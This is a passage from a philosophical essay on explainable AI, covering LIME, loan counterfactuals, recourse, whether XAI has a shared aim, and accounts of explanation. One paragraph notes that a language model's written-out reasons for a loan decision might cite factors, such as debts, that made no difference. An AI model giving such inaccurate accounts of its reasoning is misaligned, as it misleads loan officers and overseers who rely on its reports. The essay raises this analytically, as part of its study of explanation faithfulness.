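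They tried this on a German credit data set. A 32-year-old man wanted to borrow \$1,938 over 24 months, and the model rated him a risky customer. In the nearest counterfactual, he was 38. The new search found that he could instead wait one year and borrow \$800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the actions taken from counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than those from the new search when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on the causal equations, which the researchers estimated with simple linear regressions, and on their formula for how much effort an action takes.

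Buchholz accepts the objection, but he says that acting on a counterfactual may fail because the model's mechanism might not reflect the true underlying mechanism. That is a different problem from the applicant's, since the bank would still refuse her after she changed jobs even if Model A predicted repayment perfectly. She lacks information about how her own actions would change the model's inputs. Buchholz's remedy, which is to specify a topic other than the model's input-output relation when the goal is recourse, fits her problem better than his explanation does.

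Buchholz also goes further than the result he relies on. Karimi and colleagues show that counterfactuals do not guarantee recourse, but he concludes that they should not be used for it. In the example, the income counterfactual would have worked if her employer had given her a rise, and it would have been good advice if it had come with a warning about tenure. A counterfactual about her debts would also have worked, provided that paying them off changed nothing else.

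### Can LIME's users understand it?

Buchholz doubts that LIME is appropriate for the users Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind, or that it would increase those users' trust in a model. They are operators or executors rather than creators, and may lack the mathematics to benefit from a local approximation. He suggests that a simple sentence, like the ones about birds, may help them more. Liao and Varshney have a similar but more general worry that researchers often developed XAI algorithms with no particular use in mind, or mainly for model developers.

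For the 2016 LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with human subjects, two of them with people who had no training in ML.

In the first experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had to judge which of two text classifiers would do better in the real world. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers. The other was the same kind of classifier, but the researchers had removed many of the misleading words from its training data. The flawed classifier scored higher on the original test posts, with 94.0 per cent correct against 88.6. On 1,638 web pages about religion, which were a better test of what it had learned, it got 57.3 per cent right against 69.0. Without seeing these figures, the workers compared explanations from both classifiers side by side, for at most six documents and with at most six words in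 each explanation.

The experiment had four versions, with 100 people in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler technique that removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes or it reaches the word limit. The documents were either random or chosen to cover the important words without repetition. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions, but they did better with LIME than with the simpler technique, and better with the chosen documents than with random ones. The simpler technique closely resembles a counterfactual search, because it looks for words whose removal would change the output. The experiment is therefore also a small comparison of the two approaches for one task, choosing between models.

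In the second experiment, Mechanical Turk workers tried to repair the flawed classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each looked at explanations for ten documents, and the researchers retrained the classifier once per person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, and a round took each person 3.6 minutes on average. With the chosen documents, the workers removed about 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

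These people could tell from a few words that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, without needing to know what a linear approximation is. Buchholz's doubt therefore looks mistaken for short texts. It is more plausible for tables of numbers, where LIME's output might be a weight of −1/3 for an income between 28 and 36. A bank teller could easily misread that, and the experiments with religious texts don't show otherwise.

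The third experiment used images and a different group of people. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed its predictions for ten photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in ML, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of the change could come from asking the same students to think about it again. The researchers chose students with training because the task requires some familiarity with misleading correlations, so the experiment doesn't show how well laypeople would have done.

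This experiment also raises a question about the goal, which Buchholz takes to be increasing users' trust in the model. LIME failed by that standard, because the number of students who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. But the classifier was bad, and Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people decide *whether* to trust a model, so they counted the fall as a success. If that is the goal, the suggestion to use simple sentences instead becomes doubtful. Hendricks and colleagues' program describes visible features compatible with the classifier's output. For a photograph of a wolf, a program of that kind might mention the ears and the muzzle even if the classifier had relied only on the snow. The sentence would be easy to understand and might well increase users' trust in a model they should not trust.

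Explanations also do not reliably increase trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment in which explanations did not increase people's self-reported trust in any condition, and lowered it for the most accurate classifier. Yet people were more willing to accept that classifier's predictions when they saw an explanation faithful to it than when they saw none. For the worst classifier, explanations affected neither measure. So even with one group of people and one classifier, whether explanations serve the goal of trust can depend on whether researchers ask people about their trust or observe their behavior.

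### How much the principle contributes

Both verdicts rest on the means-end principle, but each also needs a factual premise. The verdict on counterfactuals needs the premise that people's actions change features that the counterfactual holds fixed, such as job tenure. The verdict on LIME needs the premise that its users, such as bank tellers, don't know enough mathematics to make use of a list of weights. If either premise is false in some setting, the principle supports the opposite verdict there. Karimi and colleagues reached their objection by causal reasoning, without any means-end epistemology.

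The principle is still useful for deciding which evidence is relevant. Someone who wants to defend LIME for bank tellers can't rely on the result with the 27 graduate students, because students and tellers are different stakeholders. A better test would be to give tellers LIME's weights for several loan decisions, some of them from a model with a known fault, and see whether they notice the fault. Buchholz plausibly claims that counterfactual statements suit applicants because they presuppose no familiarity with ML, but he cites no experiment in which applicants read them.

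Buchholz also does not specify how much an instrument has to help to count as one that "furthers" recourse under the principle, and his verdict on counterfactuals depends on the answer. When the applicant took the new job, her probability of approval under Model A rose from about 5 per cent to about 12 per cent, and the bank still refused her. If an instrument furthers recourse only when it guarantees approval, the income counterfactual fails, but so would any advice based on a slightly inaccurate causal model. If improving people's chances is enough, the counterfactual passes, even for her.

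## Is the shared aim too general, or too narrow, to unify the field?

Asking what somebody wants to explain, to whom and why can help a bank choose between LIME and a counterfactual. That doesn't make XAI one field, because plumbers also choose their tools by asking what the job is. An aim that unifies a field should be shared by everyone in it, exclude at least some people outside it, and explain or guide what its members do. "To do good work" is too general, since every honest researcher has that aim and it excludes almost nobody. "To fit a simple model near one input" is too narrow because nobody who works on counterfactuals is trying to do that.

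### Substituting the definition

Buchholz's general aim is to provide instruments that produce explanations of ML methods, where "explanations" means whatever XAI techniques output. Replacing the word with its definition gives:

*XAI seeks to provide instruments that produce the outputs of XAI techniques, as applied to ML methods.*

Everyone in XAI seeks to provide instruments that produce the outputs of XAI techniques, but only in the way that astrologers seek to provide instruments that produce the outputs of astrological techniques. Someone who did not already know which techniques belong to XAI could not find out from this description.

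Suppose a researcher runs three programs on the newsgroup classifier from the LIME paper. LIME returns large weights on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A testing program returns an accuracy of 94 per cent, and a compression program returns a smaller copy of the classifier. Most people would call only the weights an explanation. But Buchholz's definition makes the accuracy figure an explanation if and only if accuracy testing is an XAI technique. We therefore have to know which techniques belong to XAI before we can apply the aim.

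The general aim has some content, since the words "of ML methods" exclude a program that explains why a bridge collapsed. These words restrict what a technique explains, but not the kind of output it produces.

Buchholz can be read more charitably as pointing at examples instead of giving a definition. "Explanations" then refers to a list of familiar outputs, such as LIME's weights, counterfactual statements and sentences about birds. His claim that the people who produce them want to affect what somebody believes, knows or understands is then not a tautology, because it would be false of a bank that only used LIME to prune its loan model. But to decide whether a new technique also produces explanations, we would still need to know what the examples have in common.

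In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook take the goal of XAI to be making AI systems explainable by reducing their opacity, and they count any information that removes opacity as an explanation. Buchholz also starts from opaque methods, but his definition of "explanations" leaves opacity out. Adding it would help. The weight on "Posting" would then count as an explanation because it shows what the classifier relied on, while the accuracy figure would not, because it shows nothing about how the classifier works. It would also become possible for a technique to fail to achieve the aim.

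A drawback of this repair is that it may exclude some outputs that Buchholz includes. For example, a reader could learn about grebes from the sentence about the Western Grebe's long white neck without learning anything about the classifier.

### The circularity objection

Buchholz argues from the general aim that one can frame problems of XAI as problems of means-end epistemology. He anticipates a different objection, that he designed the aim to support this argument, since "instruments" are means and producing "explanations" is an epistemic end. He replies that he worded the aim as broadly as possible to make it uncontroversial.

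This answers a suspicion about his motives better than it answers the objection, because a broad premise can still contain the conclusion. It also makes the emptiness objection harder to answer, because broader wording leaves less to dispute and readers learn less about XAI from it.

The argument is still not circular if it relies on evidence that people in XAI want somebody to learn from the outputs, rather than on the wording of the aim. Such evidence exists for LIME and counterfactual explanations.

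### Filling in the blanks

Buchholz's best defence against the charge that the general aim is empty is that he refines it by adding a topic and a stakeholder. Once somebody specifies these, the refined aim excludes a lot. For example, if the refused applicant wants to know what income Model B requires, it excludes both LIME's local weights and an accuracy figure.

The developers of every XAI technique want to explain some topic to some stakeholder, but they do not all have the same topic and stakeholder in mind. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to explain predictions to a model's users, while Wachter and colleagues wanted to explain decisions to the people affected. The aim they share is therefore much weaker than an aim to explain one particular topic to one particular stakeholder. Similarly, everyone waiting at a railway station wants to go somewhere, but there may be no single place they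 all want to go.

A shared form can still matter if it requires the same things of everyone. The passengers all need a ticket, and perhaps everyone in XAI needs to say what they are explaining and to whom. The table shows the aims both with their blanks open and with the blanks filled in for the applicant.

| Aim | Whose developers had it? | What it excludes | What it guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | LIME and counterfactuals | tools for explaining things other than ML | nothing |
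| Refined, left open | LIME and counterfactuals | uses that inform nobody, such as pruning a loan model | naming a topic and a stakeholder |
| Refined, for an applicant who asks what income is enough | counterfactuals | LIME's local weights for Model B | the choice of technique |
| Extended, left open | LIME and counterfactuals | explanations that serve no further purpose, if there are any | naming a goal as well |
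| Extended, for the same applicant, with recourse as the goal | counterfactuals | advice that ignores the side effects of her actions | the choice of technique and the warnings to add |

Adding a goal hardly restricts the open form of the aim, because people rarely produce explanations for no reason and Buchholz allows the goal to be epistemic or practical. Specifying the goal restricts the aim a great deal, but then fewer people share it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project, allowing more than one answer. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust each got 58.8 per cent, debugging 52.9 per cent, and complying with regulations 8.8 per cent.

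The open forms of the aim require little, but many researchers may not meet even those requirements. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 XAI papers from three large ML conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed new methods, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. These figures are rough. When the researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand, they agreed with 88 per cent of them. In their survey, 44.1 per cent of respondents had found it difficult to explain results to end users. The researchers attribute this to people producing explanations without clearly specifying who they are for. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blogger who signs as Jessica similarly complains that the field has never been good at establishing what an explanation is supposed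 to do.

Researchers can have a reader in mind without formally defining one, so these figures don't show how many specify no stakeholder at all. But they raise a problem for the refined aim as a description of the field. Buchholz says that researchers specify topics and stakeholders "explicitly or implicitly". If a paper that never mentions a reader can still specify one implicitly, it is hard to see what evidence could count against his claim. Otherwise, the refined aim may be false of a good part of the field. It works better as advice, because it gives researchers who have never considered who will read the output something useful to do.

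### Hammers and violin bows

Buchholz concludes that XAI has a common methodology, which is to develop appropriate means for given ends. But he points out that this kind of reasoning is common elsewhere. In his example, a hammer is a better means than a violin bow for driving a nail into a wall, but the bow is better for practising a sonata. A toolmaker could adopt a version of the refined aim, such as providing instruments that drive fastener *t* into material *s*.

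He thinks means-end epistemology goes beyond this truism because it makes the relations between means and ends more precise and gives them normative force. But hammers involve the same sort of normative force, since someone who wants a nail in the wall ought to use something that will drive it in. "If and only if" also applies equally to nails and explanations.

XAI differs from carpentry in its ends, since a hammer is used to change a wall, while LIME is supposed to change what somebody believes. But making telescopes and writing textbooks also aim to change beliefs. Requiring that people learn about an ML model excludes telescopes but not accuracy tests. To exclude those, we must also require that people learn something about how the model works. Together, these restrictions mark out XAI fairly well, but they all come from what people in XAI want somebody to learn, not from the mere fact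 that XAI techniques are means to an end.

### Can a field have an aim?

In *Scientific Progress* (2023), the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom argues that science has no overarching aims, because people have aims and activities do not. For the same reason, he would object to asking what XAI aims at. Buchholz avoids this objection because he uses "the aim of XAI" to mean the aims of the people involved. But these people want many things. A doctoral student may want a publication, and staff in a bank's complaints department may want to close a complaint.

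In an earlier paper, "Aimless Science" (2014), Rowbottom mentions a game of chess in which he was playing not to lose, though he would have taken a win if he had spotted one. So even when the rules of an activity define success, a participant can aim at something else. He accepts that one can usually find out what a small community of researchers is trying to do, but he distinguishes the aims of people who study the biomechanics of human locomotion from the aims of biomechanics. By this standard, we can reasonably talk about what the three developers of LIME wanted, but a claim about everyone in XAI needs much more evidence than four techniques can provide.

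Rowbottom recommends replacing claims about the aim of science with more specific claims, which may be descriptive, evaluative, normative or definitional. This helps with Buchholz's formulations, which mix several of these. The general aim mostly defines XAI, and the emptiness objection is an objection to that definition. Buchholz's table of four techniques is descriptive, so one could test it by asking the developers what they wanted. The principle that an end determines which instruments one ought to adopt is normative, and it could be correct even if the definition were useless. Rowbottom also quotes the philosopher David Resnik, who complained that aims that merely describe scientific conduct are "too general and abstract to offer genuine guidance".

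Rowbottom does allow a substitute for the aim of science, which he calls a hypothetically rational aim. As Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, reports it, X is such an aim in doing science if and only if doing science raises the probability of achieving X more than any other possible activity would. The probability is "aleatory", meaning an objective chance as opposed to somebody's confidence. For any activity A, the condition is that

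P(X | A) > P(X | B) for every other possible activity B,

provided that A raises the chance of X at all. Nobody needs to have the aim, so the question of whose aim it is does not arise.

Applying this condition to XAI does not rescue the general aim, because the condition is either too easy or very hard to meet, depending on how one describes X. If X is the production of explanations in Buchholz's sense, XAI meets the condition automatically, because nothing else produces the outputs of XAI techniques. XAI would also meet it if X were the publication of XAI papers, but publishing papers is not what unifies the field. If X is instead that refused applicants learn what income would have been enough, work on counterfactuals raises the chance of this, but persuading banks to use simple rules and print them on the application form might raise it more.

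The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defends shared aims in another way. Some scientists want to discover God's plan and others want to find the true laws of nature, but he thinks they still share an aim because the same criterion determines whether their work succeeds. For him this criterion is empirical adequacy, which roughly means that a theory is correct about everything observable. On this view, the doctoral student and the complaints department would be no problem for Buchholz if XAI had its own criterion of success.

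The closest candidate for a shared aim is faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation match what the model really does. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that 56 per cent of the 617 papers in the sample claimed to test it, and only 11 per cent included studies with users. Among the 34 people in their survey, 23.5 per cent had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Faithfulness is therefore far from a universally accepted criterion. On Buchholz's account it would also be the wrong one, because an explanation can match the model perfectly without teaching a stakeholder anything. Van Fraassen's argument therefore gives the field at best a different shared aim, concerning the relation between an explanation and a model.

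Whether XAI has a common aim may matter less than it seems. In his reply to Rowbottom, also titled *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén agrees that science probably has no aim beyond those of individual scientists, but he denies that this prevents us from judging its progress. Sharpening a knife improves it, although knives have no aims, and a friend's health can improve even if he is trying to ruin it. Similarly, a version of LIME that more bank tellers could understand would be better for tellers whether or not XAI as a whole aimed at this. Buchholz can use his principle to choose between instruments as long as someone has an end. He needs a common aim only for his further claim that XAI is one field.

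### Models that are readable from the start

The general aim may also be too narrow. It does not directly cover work on interpretable models, though Buchholz calls this work a "part of XAI". He cites Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. So by his own description, not everyone in XAI shares the general aim.

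One could avoid this counterexample by defining XAI more narrowly. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, use "XAI" only for post hoc techniques and treat interpretable models separately. The counterexample then no longer applies, but only because of how they use the term.

Model B, which approves anyone with an income of at least 45, shows why the exclusion is awkward for Buchholz in particular. If the bank prints this rule on the application form, the applicant learns what a counterfactual would have told her, and also that her debts are irrelevant and that an income of 44 would not help. The bank has achieved the same epistemic end more fully, without using an instrument to produce an explanation. Choosing a readable model furthers this end, so Buchholz's principle gives him no reason to exclude that choice.

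Buchholz could widen "instrument" to include training procedures that produce readable models, such as one that limits a decision tree to a few branches. The aim would then cover both parts of XAI, including their disagreement over whether post hoc techniques achieve the end at all. Rudin doubts that they do because, as Kästner and Crook quote her, they "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". This dispute about means presupposes that both sides want people to understand what a model is doing. It is therefore some of the better evidence for a shared aim, although it comes from the part of XAI that Buchholz sets aside. The dispute has limits, because nobody yet knows how to build many modern models, including large language models, in a readable form.

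### Research on network internals

Mechanistic interpretability, or research into how the learned parts of a neural network work together, is too common to dismiss as a marginal case. Of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 19 per cent were about it, and 31 per cent were about concept-based explanations, which often involve a network's internals too. Feature attribution, the category that includes LIME, was the subject of 18 per cent. Papers could belong to more than one category.

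Kästner and Crook think that such research does not fit the usual picture of XAI, in which methods deliver explanations to specific stakeholders in particular contexts. They call this picture "crucially incomplete". Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers generated images that strongly activated particular neurons and sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections back from the neurons that detect curves and found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters over five layers, which combines simple line detectors into curve detectors. To check it, they tested the neurons on artificial images and built a copy of the circuit by setting the weights by hand. The copy responded much like the original.

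This research has a topic in Buchholz's sense, namely how part of the network detects curves. A stakeholder is harder to find, because nobody had received a decision from the curve detectors or had to act on one. If the researchers counted as stakeholders because they asked for the explanation and received it, every inquiry would have a stakeholder, and requiring one would exclude nothing.

The general aim also fits the tools used in the project better than it fits the project itself. The program that generates images is an instrument, and its output is a picture. People worked out how the circuit works by combining many such outputs, considering rival hypotheses and running further tests. No XAI technique outputs their account, so by Buchholz's stipulation it isn't an explanation, although readers learn far more about the network from it than from any of the pictures.

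A more recent case fits more easily. Boge describes work by Wetzel (2025) that uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to match given data, to turn what a neural network has learned into an expression that people can read. Here an instrument does produce the explanation, the topic is what the network has learned, and a scientist who wants to know which variables matter is a plausible stakeholder. Boge warns that researchers have so far done this kind of work on well-understood benchmark data, and that new data may be much harder.

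So the shared aim does not exclude research on internals in general, but it is hard to apply to projects whose users nobody has identified yet. Buchholz holds that we can judge whether a technique is suitable only if we first specify the epistemic end in enough detail. Kästner and Crook want general knowledge of a network precisely because it may help in situations that nobody has foreseen. They mention CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which mistook an apple for a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers who studied its internals found neurons that respond to both pictures and words, which made the mistake easy to explain. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner would matter to many people, but the researchers could discover these neurons without knowing who those people were.

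### Reasoning that a model writes out

Language models can write out the steps by which they supposedly reach an answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Moshkovitz and colleagues list chain-of-thought explanations among post hoc XAI techniques, alongside LIME and counterfactuals. But LIME is a separate program from the loan model a bank runs it on, whereas a language model that assesses a loan application and writes out reasons produces both the decision and the explanation.

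One could say that the instrument is the request for reasons. The bank adds a line to its instructions, and the model returns text about the decision for a loan officer to read. The account then has an instrument, a topic and a stakeholder, so it satisfies the refined aim. But it may be false. LIME and the counterfactual search both query the model, whereas the model's text might mention the applicant's debts even if they had made no difference. Buchholz can't exclude such accounts for this reason, however, because he includes the bird sentences, which have the same weakness.

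If we require explanations to reduce opacity, the paragraphs count only if they reveal something about how the model reached its decision, and somebody has to test whether they do. A failed attempt might still belong to XAI, since people can fail to achieve an aim, but it must have been an attempt to inform someone. A developer may have a model write out its steps only because doing so improves its answers, without caring whether anyone reads them. But Buchholz counts people who apply XAI as well as those who develop it, so a loan officer who reads the same steps to find out why the model refused an applicant would be using them as XAI.

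## Are the outputs explanations in one and the same sense?

People in XAI who all say they want to produce explanations may not share an aim, just as two people who say they are going to the bank are going to different places if one wants a loan and the other wants to fish. If LIME's developers mean one thing by "explanation" and people who work on counterfactuals mean another, the general aim is two aims with one name. Buchholz avoids choosing a meaning by using "explanation" for whatever XAI techniques output, but this stipulation can't show that the people who use the word want the same thing.

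Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what an explanation is. In 2021, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher proposed that explainable AI borrow one of the definitions from that debate. Páez describes their proposal in detail in *Axe the X in XAI* in order to reject it.

### Four accounts from the philosophy of science

Erasmus and colleagues argue that four existing accounts apply to neural networks just as they apply to natural phenomena:

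- On the deductive-nomological account, which the philosopher Carl Hempel developed, an explanation is a valid argument that derives an event from general laws and particular facts, all of them true. For a network that classifies an image, the laws would be its weights and connections, plus the rule that it picks the most probable class, and the particular facts would be the input values.
- On the inductive-statistical account, also Hempel's, the laws are statistical and the argument only makes the event highly probable. Erasmus and colleagues use details of the training process as the laws, and what they explain is the network's accuracy instead of a single output.
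- On the causal-mechanical account, one explains an event by citing the causal processes and interactions behind it, such as collisions between particles. In a network, these would be the signals that pass from node to node.
- On the new mechanist account, one explains a phenomenon by showing how it regularly arises from certain entities and their activities. In a network, the entities could be the nodes and the activities could be their calculations.

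Their general reason is that complexity doesn't stop something from being an explanation. If a fact follows from one law, it also follows from fifty laws that together entail that law, although fifty are harder to understand. A network's millions of weights would make its explanation long, but not impossible.

For example, the formula of Model A, the invented loan model that adds up weighted income and debt, serves as the law. The applicant's income of 30 and debts of 10 are the particular facts. Together, the formula and these facts entail log-odds of −3, and so a refusal.

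Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that a network's outputs have explanations in four senses of the word, the ambiguity remains. Their argument doesn't show that LIME or the counterfactual search produces any of those explanations, and nobody needs either technique to list a network's weights.

### Do the four accounts fit a neural network?

Páez thinks the claim that opaque models are scientifically explainable is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that somebody can always accurately describe what produced the output.

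He argues against the deductive-nomological account on the grounds that people cannot make sense of how a network's parameters relate to its inputs. Erasmus and colleagues had already conceded that an explanation can be hard to understand, so his objection counts against them only if an explanation has to be intelligible, which they deny.

He also argues that nobody can verify the parameters, because many different parameter values fit the training data equally well. That is a good reason not to infer the values from the data, but a bank that runs the network already has them. The applicant lacks access to them, which limits who can give the explanation, but the explanation still exists.

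Páez's best argument is that a trained model is not a law. Hempel did not allow laws to refer to particular things or to be shorthand for a finite list of particular facts. Páez describes a trained model as such a list, made up of statements about individual weights. Yet earlier in the same chapter he compares models to laws of nature because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. Model A's formula covers any income and any debt, so it is not just a finite list. But it describes one bank's model, so Hempel's ban on references to particular things excludes it. Hempel's account therefore does not apply as he stated it, though it might apply under a looser notion of law.

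The inductive-statistical account has a worse problem. Suppose the newsgroup classifier from the LIME paper correctly labels 94 per cent of atheist posts. One could argue that because a post came from the atheism group, the classifier was very likely to label it "Atheism". Páez points out that arguing this way only repeats that the model is reliable. It leaves out LIME's finding that the classifier relied on message headers.

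Páez rejects both causal accounts because nodes pass numbers to one another, not energy or momentum. The computer's circuits involve physical causes, but each run of a program can use different parts of the hardware, so one can't match those causes with the steps of the calculation.

Much depends on what counts as a cause. On a manipulationist view, X causes Y if changing X would change Y or its probability, so a network's weights are among the causes of its output. The researchers who found a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, and built a copy of it by hand, described a causal mechanism in this sense. Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues did not choose a counterfactual theory of causation, which would suit networks better. Their reason was that such theories make explanation depend too much on context.

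### Understanding as the aim

Páez concludes that XAI should stop relying on the word "explanation". He calls a stipulated definition "entirely unworkable and arbitrary", a criticism that would also apply to Buchholz's definition. He proposes that providing understanding is what all XAI methods have in common.

Knowing a cause is not enough for understanding. A student who has memorised that carbon dioxide causes global warming may not understand why it does, because she also needs some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. Páez follows philosophers who treat understanding as an ability to tell what would have happened if things had been different, and how to bring about a change one wants. This ability comes in degrees, and researchers can test it by watching what people do.

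An applicant who knows only that an income of 45 would have been enough has very little of this ability. She can answer one what-if question, but she cannot tell whether paying off her debts would help.

Páez cites experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, people who saw only counterfactuals about a system's advice were no better at identifying the decisive factor, or at predicting the advice in new situations, than people who saw no explanation. Rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice. In another, maps of the important parts of images did little to help people predict a network's output for new images. He also mentions a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included user studies. He therefore prefers simplified models of the whole system, such as short decision trees, which are never completely faithful but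 may be "true enough".

This evidence is a problem for Páez's own proposal. If XAI methods share the feature that they *provide* understanding, LIME and counterfactuals barely qualify. If the methods share only that their developers *want* to provide it, then it matters what the developers want, and Páez quotes Wachter and colleagues as wanting to help a person "act rather than merely understand".

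On his definition, knowing how to bring about a desired change is part of understanding, so the conflict with Wachter and colleagues is milder than it sounds. But then a single correct what-if answer already counts as a little understanding, so achieving the aim takes hardly more than achieving Buchholz's. It still has an advantage over Buchholz's stipulation, because a technique can fail to achieve this aim.

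### Explanations as rules that cover other outcomes

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman keeps the word "explanation" and takes its definition from another philosopher, James Woodward. On this manipulationist definition, an explanation is a generalisation that covers the actual case and also shows what happens in at least one case with a different outcome. For a model b and an input X₁, it is a rule G such that

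G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± δ, and G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± δ for some X₂ with b(X₂) ≠ b(X₁)

where δ is the largest error that one will accept. The two loan models show how LIME and a single counterfactual do on this test.

For Model A, a LIME-style fit to the log-odds passes with no error because the fitted line is identical to the model. It gives −3 for the applicant and 0 for someone with the same debts and an income of 45.

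Model B approves anyone with an income of at least 45. The line fitted to incomes between 25 and 35 fails for this model because it is flat and so predicts a refusal for everyone.

The line fitted to incomes between 10 and 50 shows that the minimal definition is easy to satisfy by accident. The line gives 0.125 for the applicant, where the model gives 0, and only 0.37 at an income of 45, where the model already returns 1. If we accept errors of up to 0.125, the line matches the model for the applicant and for incomes from roughly 76 to 91, so it technically counts as an explanation. But those incomes are far outside the sampled range, and the line matches the model there only because any line with an upward slope eventually reaches 1.

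A single counterfactual fails for another reason. It is correct about the refusal at 30 and the approval at 45, but gives no rule that connects them. Calling the pair a two-line rule would make any two examples a generalisation. Páez quotes Buijsman's view that "a counterfactual is only helpful when it suggests a reasonable generalization". The applicant would probably supply one herself, such as "45 or more is enough". This is right for Model B, and for Model A as long as her debts are no higher than 10.

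The manipulationist definition gives "explanation" a single meaning, but LIME's output meets that definition only sometimes, and a bare counterfactual never does. The people who developed these techniques could still share an aim and miss it. It is less plausible that they were all aiming to meet this definition, because Wachter and colleagues deliberately offered applicants a counterfactual without the rule behind it. The definition works better as a standard for judging outputs. Buijsman also uses it to rank them, counting an explanation as deeper if it answers more what-if questions. For Model B, the bank would do best on this measure by printing the rule "we approve incomes of 45 or more".

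### Several kinds of explanation

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types of explanation instead of seeking a single meaning. Like Zednik, Yao starts from Marr's levels of analysis, but adds a level for the social role in which people use a model.

| Type | What it is about | Examples | Where one intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | what led to a particular output | LIME, saliency maps | the trained model |
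| Explication | making an output understandable to a person | tools that present features as contrasts | the way one presents information |
| Expectation | the model's general regularities | models that combine features only by adding | the model's architecture |
| Role | whether the model's use suits its social setting | human review, regulation | procedures and rules for its use |

Yao does not classify Wachter and colleagues' technique by name, but a loan counterfactual seems to belong to two types. It concerns what would change a particular output, and it presents this as a contrast, which Yao lists among the things that help people understand. The types also depend on one another, because even a clear explication has to match what the model computed, and checking that requires a diagnosis. Yao compares diagnostic methods to an aeroplane's flight recorder, whose data are only the start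 of an accident investigation, and recommends calling these methods "AI Model Diagnostics" so that people do not give them too much authority.

According to Yao, the four types belong together because each identifies where somebody could intervene to get the effect they want. This is a weak connection. Requiring a loan officer to review every refusal may be an excellent intervention, but it doesn't explain why the bank refused anyone.

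A word can cover several types of thing without being ambiguous. "Vehicle" covers bicycles and lorries in a single sense, whereas "bank" has separate senses for lenders and riversides. If "explanation" is like "vehicle", Buchholz can accept all of Yao's types as explanations that differ in topic and stakeholder, but he then has to say what they have in common, as one can for vehicles.

### One theory that answers many questions

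Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, look for unity in the theory that explanations draw on. A scientific theory can answer many different questions, and they propose building a theory of an opaque model that can do the same. They take their standards for this theory from van Fraassen's philosophy of science. It must agree with all the model's observed behaviour, predict its behaviour on new inputs well, and be revisable by an algorithm. Among theories that meet these conditions, users may choose the one most useful to them, for instance because it is shorter.

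Their algorithm, CoBoT, builds its theory out of boxes, which are ranges of values with a class attached. For each input, it records the model's output and uses a feature attribution method, such as LIME, to choose the features that mattered most. It then looks at the boxes for that set of features:

- If the input is in a box with the right class, nothing changes.
- If it is in no box, CoBoT makes a new one around it and tries to merge boxes of the same class, without letting any boxes overlap.
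- If it is in a box with the wrong class, CoBoT breaks up that box and rebuilds from the recorded inputs.

Suppose CoBoT has processed Model B's refusals at incomes of 20, 30 and 44 and its approvals at 45 and 60, and the attribution method selected income each time. CoBoT would have a "refuse" box from 20 to 44 and an "approve" box from 45 to 60, and it would use these boxes to answer two kinds of question. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her, it returns the box she is in. If she asks for a contrast, it also returns the nearest box with a different class, which starts at 45.

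Müller and colleagues tested CoBoT on neural networks trained on three data sets. For a network that sorts abalone into three classes, 13 boxes based on LIME, with up to four features each, matched the network's answer for 98 per cent of new inputs. On another data set, boxes based on LIME matched at most 47 per cent, while boxes based on a different attribution method reached 98 per cent. For more than half of the inputs, LIME had given no feature a positive weight, so CoBoT had no features from which to build boxes. The same problem could arise with Model B, since a narrow LIME fit gives both of its features a weight of zero.

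These percentages do not mean that a person could use the boxes to predict what the network will do. Before CoBoT can look up a new input, it must run the network and the attribution method on it to determine which features to use. Müller and colleagues present the algorithm as a proof of concept and did not test whether its answers help people.

CoBoT shows that one could derive a local explanation and a contrastive one from a single source. But this proposal for unifying the outputs is not evidence that they already had a common meaning. CoBoT also uses LIME's weights only as input, not as one of the explanations.

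### Explaining the model or explaining the world

What the outputs are supposed to explain is also ambiguous. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) distinguish a narrow sense of XAI, which covers explaining how models work, from a broad sense, which also covers explaining the patterns in the world that models have learned. They think LIME can serve both purposes.

Explaining a model's output is different from explaining the outcome it predicts. For example, one model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. A negative weight on asthma would help explain that rating, but not why these patients died less often. It could still lead a researcher to suspect that hospitals had treated them faster.

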